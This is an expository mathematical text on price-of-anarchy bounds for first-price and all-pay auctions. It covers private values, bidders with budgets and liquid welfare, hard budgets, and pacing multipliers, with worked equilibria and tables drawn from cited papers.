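Revenue can fall further than welfare in the first-price auction. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1, make the same bid t as in the example above, and each win half the time. Welfare is then optimal, but the seller receives only 1 − 2/e, or about 26% of the second-highest value. The bidders in effect collude, although neither could gain by committing to another bid. Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue can't fall below this share, whether or not bidders overbid. The guaranteed share rises quickly with the number of bidders. For n bidders with equal values, it is 1 − n/e^(n−1), which is 59%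 for three bidders and 91% for five.

### Bidders who know only their own value

Suppose that each bidder draws her valuation v_i from a known distribution, independently of the others, and sees only her own draw. A strategy specifies what she bids for each valuation she might have. In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, she can't gain by bidding differently at any of these valuations, given the distributions of her rivals' valuations and their strategies. The price of anarchy is the largest ratio of expected optimal welfare to expected equilibrium welfare.

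The deviations used in the smoothness proof depend on every bidder's valuation. With private values, a bidder cannot work them out, because she does not know whether her value for an item is the highest or which items the optimal allocation gives her.

The *extension theorem* solves this problem by having the bidder draw valuations for her rivals from the known distributions and deviate as if they were real. For example, suppose Alice values the item in an all-pay auction at 0.6 and Bob's value is uniform on [0, 1]. Alice draws a value for Bob from this distribution. If it is below 0.6, which happens with probability 60%, she bids uniformly at random between 0 and 0.6. Otherwise she bids 0.

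Let w_−i be the valuations that bidder i makes up for her rivals. The proof then goes as follows:

1. In equilibrium, bidder i doesn't gain by switching to the deviation b_i*(v_i, w_−i).
2. Her rivals' bids depend on their true valuations, which are independent of both v_i and w_−i. The list (v_i, w_−i) is therefore a complete new draw of everyone's valuations, unrelated to the bids she faces.
3. Her expected utility from deviating is thus the same as in a different experiment: draw a list of valuations w, separately draw a list of equilibrium bids b, and let bidder i deviate to b_i*(w) with valuation w_i. The same two draws work for every bidder.
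4. The smoothness inequality holds for every pair of w and b. Averaging it over both draws gives Σ_i E[u_i] ≥ λ · E[OPT] − μ · E[R].

The remaining steps and the bound of max(1, μ)/λ are the same as for known values. With XOS bidders and independent valuations, the price of anarchy is therefore at most 2 for simultaneous all-pay auctions and at most 1.58 for simultaneous first-price auctions, even if the bidders' distributions differ.

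Syrgkanis and Tardos extend the argument to sequential auctions, where a bidder's deviation also depends on how she would have bid before the item she wants comes up. Step 2 would fail if she used her own equilibrium bids, because they depend on her true valuation, which also determines the item she wants, and her rivals can react to them. In the *bluffing* technique, she therefore also makes up a valuation for herself, bids as someone with that valuation would until the auction for the item she wants, and only then acts on her true one. Her rivals see the bids of an ordinary participant and respond as usual, so the bounds for sequential auctions also hold for private values.

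This theorem requires independent valuations. If they are correlated, a bidder can infer something from her own valuation about her rivals' valuations, and hence about the bids she faces. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the price of anarchy of some smooth auctions then grows without bound as the numbers of bidders and items increase.

A first-price auction for one item keeps its bound of 1.58 when values are correlated, because each bidder can use a deviation that depends only on her own value. She bids a random fraction of that value, and she can't lose money even if someone else values the item more. The uniform bid in the all-pay proof lacks this property, since a bidder who makes it without having the highest value may lose the auction and still have to pay. The proof of the bound of 2 therefore doesn't extend to all-pay auctions with correlated values.

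### What private values cost

If all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, a first-price auction for one item has a single equilibrium, which is efficient. With two bidders and values uniform on [0, 1], each bids half her value. Under the all-pay rule, a bidder with value v bids v²/2, and the bidder with the higher value again wins.

When bidders' values have different distributions, the all-pay auction loses efficiency more easily than the first-price auction. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (2026) proves that an all-pay auction between two bidders is always efficient only if their distributions are identical. A first-price auction can be efficient even when the distributions differ. In an example from *First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient*, Alice's value is always 2 and Bob's is uniform on [0, 1]. Alice bids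 1 and always wins, because the savings from a lower bid would not make up for her lower chance of winning.

Under the all-pay rule, a constant bid of 1 can't be part of an equilibrium. Bob would stop bidding, and Alice would then lower her bid. The equilibrium is easiest to write down if Alice's value is 1 rather than 2:

- Bob bids 0 if his value v is below 1/e, and v − 1/e otherwise.
- Alice bids at most x with probability 1 + ln(x + 1/e), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

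If Alice bids x, she wins with probability x + 1/e, so she earns 1/e whatever she bids in this range. Bob's chance of winning rises at a rate of 1/(x + 1/e) as he raises his bid x. His marginal gain equals his marginal cost of 1 when x + 1/e = v, which gives the bid above. He wins with probability 1 + ln v, and the expected loss is

∫ (1 − v)(1 + ln v) dv ≈ 0.084,

where v runs from 1/e to 1. The same calculation for a value of 2 gives the second row of the table. The first-price auction has infinitely many equilibria when Alice's value is 1, and the table uses the simplest of them.

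| Alice's value | Loss, first-price | Loss, all-pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.1% |

These all-pay losses are just below the 12.5% that two bidders can lose when they know each other's values. The same limit applies here if Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's comes from any distribution on [0, 1]. Alice is indifferent between bids only if Bob's positive bids have density 1. At the bid Bob makes with value v, his chance W of winning rises at a rate of 1/v. The loss is therefore ∫ v(1 − v) · W dW, with W running from 0 to 1 and v depending on W. Since v(1 − v) never exceeds 1/4, the loss is at most 1/8. Keeping the weaker bidder's value secret can't push the ratio above 8/7 in this equilibrium.

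*First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu) proves that the price of anarchy of first-price auctions with independent private values is exactly e²/(e² − 1) ≈ 1.157, so the auction loses at most 13.5% of the optimal welfare. Before that, the best known guarantee was 74% of the optimal welfare, and the worst known instance achieved 87%.

Jin and Lu don't use smoothness. They start from the bids, because the values behind them are then easy to recover. If a bidder wins with probability F(b) when she bids b, she maximises (v − b) · F(b), and so her value must be

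v = b + F(b)/F′(b).

This approach avoids solving differential equations to get from values to bids. The proof then transforms an arbitrary equilibrium step by step, never making it more efficient, until only one family of equilibria remains. In the worst case, a bidder with value 1 faces very many rivals, each of whom has little effect alone. The highest value among these rivals is 0 about 54% of the time and never exceeds 0.73. The worst all-pay auction with known values also has one strong bidder and many weak ones.

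Losses this large require weak competition. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The paper proves that welfare is at least (1 − 1/e) + α/e of the optimum, even if values are correlated, when the second-highest value is always at least a share α of the expected highest value. With α = 1/2, this guarantees 82%. If competition is sometimes weak, the guarantee depends on the number of competitors. When m bidders reach 90% of the expected highest value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at 63% for m = 2 but rises to 74% for m = 4 and 84% for m = 16. The paper also shows that Jin and Lu's bound holds approximately if values are nearly independent.

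No comparable result seems to exist for all-pay auctions. Even for a single item, the best published upper bound for private values appears to be 2, which follows from smoothness. Roughgarden and colleagues say that work on bidders with different distributions is lacking because explicit equilibria are hard to find. Known values are a special case of private values, so lower bounds for known values also apply here. With independent private values, the price of anarchy is therefore between 1.185 and 2 for one item, and between 1.58 and 2 for many items and XOS bidders.

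## Bidders with budgets

When bidders have limited budgets, the price of anarchy rises from 2 to 3 for simultaneous all-pay auctions with subadditive bidders, and from 1.58 to 2.188 for simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS bidders. These figures refer to *liquid welfare*, which counts a bidder's value only up to what she could pay, and they assume that bidders have to stay within their budgets only on average. The all-pay auction can reach 3 even with a single item and two bidders who randomise independently.

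### Value that nobody can pay for

Suppose Alice values an item at 100 but has only 10 to spend, while Bob values it at 30 and has plenty of money. Social welfare is highest when Alice gets the item. But bids are the auction's only information about values, and Alice can bid at most 10, so even someone who values the item at 11 could outbid her.

*Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) sketches a proof that if an auction makes it optimal for n bidders to report their values truthfully, it can't guarantee more than 1/n of the optimal social welfare. Giving the item away to a random bidder already achieves that. *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021) points out that social welfare at equilibrium can be an arbitrarily small share of the optimum.

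Dobzinski and Paes Leme therefore cap each bidder's value at her budget B_i. For a random allocation, the version used here takes the average value first and then applies the cap:

LW = Σ_i min( E[v_i(X_i)], B_i ).

This is the most a seller who knew all the values and budgets could collect for the allocation. Without budgets, it equals social welfare.

| Who gets the item | Social welfare | Liquid welfare |
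|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 10 |
| Bob | 30 | 30 |
| Alice with probability 10%, otherwise Bob | 37 | 37 |

The lottery in the last row has the highest liquid welfare, because the seller could charge Alice 10 for her one-in-ten chance and Bob 27 for his nine-in-ten chance. The optimum therefore has to be taken over random allocations as well. Otherwise, an equilibrium could have higher liquid welfare than the optimum.

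Liquid welfare favours people with money. Dobzinski and Paes Leme acknowledge that it would be a repugnant goal for allocating hospital beds, but they defend it for markets such as internet advertising, where a bidder's budget is part of what she contributes to the market.

### Budgets on average and budgets on every bid

A *hard* budget limits what a bidder may spend in every outcome. A budget *in expectation* limits only her average payment, which is a reasonable model of an advertiser who takes part in thousands of auctions a day and must stay within a monthly total.

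Whether a budget is a hard limit or applies only on average can decide who wins. In an example from *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, Alice values an item at 10 and has a budget of 1. She competes in a first-price auction against Bob, who bids 1 and wins ties. If her budget is hard, she can't win. If it applies only on average, she can bid 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. She then pays 1 on average, and her expected utility is 4.

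Whether budgets are hard or hold only in expectation also affects how one should measure welfare. The same paper reports that if budgets are hard and the cap is applied to each outcome before averaging, the price of anarchy of first-price item auctions grows at least linearly with the number of bidders, even for additive valuations. The bounds of 3 and 2.188 are for budgets in expectation.

### An all-pay auction that loses two thirds

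The worst case for all-pay auctions, also from *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, has one item and two bidders. Bidder 1 values the item at H, a number above 1, and has a budget of 1/2. Bidder 2 values it at 1 and has unlimited money. The following bids are in equilibrium if ties at 0 go to bidder 1:

- Bidder 1 draws her bid uniformly from [0, 1].
- Bidder 2 bids 0 with probability 1 − 1/H and otherwise draws his bid uniformly from [0, 1].

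Up to a change of scale, the bidders would make these same bids without budgets, so the earlier check still applies. Bidder 1 earns H − 1 and bidder 2 earns zero from any bid up to 1, and higher bids cost more without improving the chance of winning. Bidder 1 spends 1/2 on average, which is exactly her budget, although half of her bids exceed it.

Bidder 2 wins with probability 1/(2H). Bidder 1's average value is therefore H − 1/2, of which liquid welfare counts only 1/2. Bidder 2's average value is 1/(2H), so

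equilibrium liquid welfare = 1/2 + 1/(2H).

To reach her cap of 1/2, bidder 1 needs to win only with probability 1/(2H). The best allocation gives her that chance and leaves the rest to bidder 2:

optimal liquid welfare = 1/2 + 1 − 1/(2H) = 3/2 − 1/(2H).

As H grows, the optimum tends to 3/2 and the equilibrium to 1/2, so the ratio tends to 3.

| H | Equilibrium liquid welfare | Optimal liquid welfare | Ratio | Share of optimal social welfare |
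|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.67 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0.550 | 1.450 | 2.64 | 95.5% |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.495 | 2.96 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 1.500 | 3.00 | 99.95% |

Ordinary social welfare, in the last column, improves as liquid welfare gets worse, because the item almost always goes to the bidder who values it most. Under liquid welfare this is a loss, since bidder 1 wins far more often than her budget justifies. The loss is easiest to interpret as forgone revenue. With H = 100, the seller collects 0.505 but could have collected nearly 1.495 with full knowledge of the values and budgets.

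Syrgkanis and Tardos earlier compared the social welfare of equilibria with the optimal liquid welfare. In this auction, the equilibrium's social welfare is 99.5 and the optimal liquid welfare is 1.495, so a guarantee of this type would not reveal any loss.

### A linear program with a few numbers per bidder

The upper bounds need a new argument, because a deviation from a smoothness proof may cost more than the bidder can afford. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* solves this by having her deviate only some of the time. Suppose the optimal allocation gives Alice an item that she values at 100, and her budget is 10. The usual all-pay deviation, a uniform bid between 0 and 100, costs 50 on average. If she makes it with probability 10% and bids 0 otherwise, it costs only 5. Against a highest rival bid of p, she still earns at least

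10% · (50 − p) = 5 − p/10 ≥ ½ · 10 − p.

This is the earlier inequality with her value of 100 replaced by her capped value of 10. The step works whenever the full deviation costs her no more on average than the items she is aiming for are worth to her. For subadditive bidders, the deviation copies the rivals' bids, and the paper meets this condition by having the bidder bid 0 whenever the copied bids add up to more than the items are worth to her. This method fails under a hard budget because even an occasional bid above the budget is too large.

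The rest of the proof is about four numbers for each bidder i:

- V_i, her liquid value in the optimal allocation
- LW_i, her liquid value in equilibrium
- P_i, her average payment in equilibrium
- C_i, the average total of the highest rival bids on the items that the optimal allocation gives her, which she would have to displace

The V_i are fixed and add up to the optimum. The linear program asks how small the sum of the LW_i can be, given the following constraints:

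1. If a bidder's average value in equilibrium reaches her budget, then LW_i equals the budget, so LW_i ≥ V_i.
2. For every other bidder, LW_i is her utility plus her payment, so the deviation gives LW_i ≥ λV_i − μC_i + P_i.
3. Nobody pays more than her liquid value: P_i ≤ LW_i.
4. The displaced bids add up to at most the revenue: Σ C_i ≤ Σ P_i.

Solving the first two constraints for V_i, adding up and using the fourth shows that the optimum is at most

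Σ LW_i (bidders at their cap) + Σ (LW_i − P_i)/λ (all others) + (μ/λ) · Σ P_i (everyone).

A bidder at her cap can appear in this sum with up to 1 + μ/λ times her liquid value, because her payment may be as large as LW_i. For the others, a higher payment lowers the middle term, so they contribute at most max(1, μ)/λ times theirs. The price of anarchy is therefore at most

max( 1/λ, 1 + μ/λ ).

Without budgets, no bidder is at a cap, and the formula is the usual max(1, μ)/λ. The additional 1 comes from bidders whose liquid value has reached its cap but whose payments still keep others from winning the items. In the example with a large H, bidder 1's liquid value of 1/2 must cover both her own optimal share of 1/2 and bidder 2's share of 1, which her bids keep him from getting.

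For all-pay auctions, λ = 1/2 and μ = 1 give a bound of 3. Other deviations can't improve it, since λ is at most μ/2 under the all-pay rule. For first-price auctions, the usual constants, λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1, would give 2.58. But a bidder can bid more aggressively, up to 84% of her value instead of 63%. This secures less when there is no competition (λ = 0.457) but makes her less sensitive to competition (μ = 0.543). Both terms of the maximum then equal 2.188, which is the improved bound.

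*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) had already given the same figure for first-price auctions with XOS bidders. It studies advertising markets where some bidders maximise utility and others maximise the value they win, subject to a minimum return on their spending.

### Which bounds rise

The table gives the price of anarchy of coarse correlated equilibria. The last two rows assume no overbidding in expectation. The two multi-unit rows assume that marginal values decrease and that each bid consists of one price and a quantity.

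| Auction and bidders | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay, subadditive | 2 | 3 |
| First-price, XOS | 1.58 | 2.188 |
| First-price, subadditive | 2 | 2.188 to 3 |
| Discriminatory | 1.58 | 2.188 |
| Second-price, any valuations | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform-price | 2.188 | 2.188 |

First-price auctions with subadditive bidders are the unsettled case. The only known deviation for these bidders is to copy their rivals' bids. It has the same constants as in the all-pay auction, so it gives an upper bound of 3. The best lower bound comes from a single-item example.

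In that example, bidder 1 values the item at a very large H and has a budget of 0.549, while bidder 2 values it at 1 and has no budget limit. Both always make the same bid, drawn at random so that it is at most x with probability 0.159/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 0.841. Bidder 2 wins when both bid 0, and bidder 1 wins otherwise, which happens 84% of the time. Bidder 1 spends her whole budget. If she committed to bids of her own, she would win only 71% of the time for the same money. Bidder 2 earns 0.159, and no other bid would earn him more. Liquid welfare is 0.549 + 0.159 = 0.708, compared with an optimum close to 1.549.

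The second-price bound does not rise, because its proof already counts a bidder's value twice, once for herself and once for the winning bids that keep others out.

Without budgets, the price of anarchy of mixed equilibria in all-pay auctions ranges from 1.185 for additive bidders to 2 for subadditive bidders. With budgets, it is 3 for additive, XOS and subadditive bidders, since any valuation of a single item is additive.

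### All-pay auctions with hard budgets

Liu and colleagues study two bidders with hard budgets. For a single item, they derive the equilibrium for any values and any two different budgets. In the example, the poor bidder has value H and a budget of 1/2, and the rich bidder has value 1 and no budget limit. Their formulas imply that the poor bidder bids 0 half the time and otherwise draws her bid uniformly from [0, 1/2]. The rich bidder almost always bids exactly 1/2, which the poor bidder can match but not beat, and he wins ties at that level. The table shows the results for H = 100.

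| | Budget on average | Hard budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the poor bidder wins | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Social welfare (optimum 100) | 99.5 | 1.12 |
| Liquid welfare (optimum 1.495) | 0.505 | 1.12 |

The hard budget eliminates almost all of the social welfare but more than doubles the liquid welfare. So the ratio of 3 depends on the poor bidder being allowed to exceed her budget some of the time.

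If the budgets are equal and less than half of the smaller value, the all-pay auction has a pure equilibrium in which both bidders bid their entire budgets. Neither can outbid the other, and an even chance of winning is worth more to each bidder than the budget.

Hard budgets also link the items, so additive bidders no longer treat each item as a separate auction. Suppose two items are each worth 3 to both bidders, and each bidder has a budget of 1. In one equilibrium, each bidder splits her budget at random, bidding x on the first item and 1 − x on the second, with x uniform between 0 and 1. If only one of the items were for sale, both would bid 1 on it. Liu and colleagues construct equilibria for two items, and for three items if both bidders have the same values and large enough budgets. Whether equilibria exist for more items is open.

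They also present a single-item auction that, according to their proof, has no equilibrium. Both budgets are 2, and the values are 4 and 3. However, the following bids are an equilibrium if ties are split evenly, as they assume for this case:

- The bidder with value 4 bids 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise draws her bid uniformly from [0, 1].
- The bidder with value 3 bids 2 with probability 1/2, bids 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise draws his bid uniformly from [0, 1].

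The first bidder earns 1 from any positive bid up to 1. If she bids 2, she wins with probability 1/2 + 1/4 and earns 4 · 3/4 − 2 = 1. The second bidder earns 0 from any bid up to 1, and 3 · 2/3 − 2 = 0 from a bid of 2. Bids between 1 and 2 are worse for both, since they win no more often than a bid of 1. The proof misses this equilibrium because it assumes that bids leave no gap below the highest one. That assumption holds without budgets, where a rival would outbid any amount that a bidder chose often, but here nobody can bid more than 2.

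Equilibria can still fail to exist because of ties, as in a first-price auction. If Bob has no money and ties are again split evenly, Alice has no best bid, because she wants to bid as little as possible above 0. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a special tie-breaking rule.

A price-of-anarchy bound covers every equilibrium of an auction, so if the auction has none, the bound holds trivially and can't be used to predict the outcome. This hardly matters if equilibria fail to exist only because of ties, since a smoothness proof still works when bids earn slightly less than the best possible result. If there are no approximate equilibria either, the bound is useful only if it also covers a broader notion, such as the coarse correlated equilibria that learning bidders approach.

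### One multiplier for all items

Pure equilibria may not exist when each bidder uses a single *multiplier*. Advertisers who take part in millions of first-price auctions often multiply all their values by the same number between 0 and 1 and bid the results, instead of choosing each bid separately.

Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, study this game for additive bidders without budgets. A pure equilibrium may not exist even with two bidders and two items. In some auctions with m items worth at most 1 each, some bidder can gain about m/25 by changing her multiplier, whatever multipliers the bidders have chosen. Deciding whether a given auction has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. When pure equilibria exist, their price of anarchy is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, and in the worst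 case even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum by this factor.

First-price auctions lose no welfare when additive bidders can choose every bid separately, so the whole loss comes from restricting each bidder to a single multiplier. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* gives an example. Suppose Alice values each of 100 items at 1. Two rivals have no use for 37 of them and value the others at 1/38, 2/39 and so on up to 63/100. Both rivals bid their full values. With a multiplier of 0, Alice gets the 37 uncontested items for free and earns 37. To win s more items, she needs a multiplier of s/(37 + s), which she then pays on all 37 + s items, so she again earns 37. If she stays at 0, welfare is 63.5 instead of 100.

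The same paper proves that the bound of 1.58 also holds for coarse correlated equilibria of this game, so the guarantee applies even when no pure equilibrium exists. When budgets apply in expectation, the bound is again 2.188, and it is tight even for mixed Nash equilibria.
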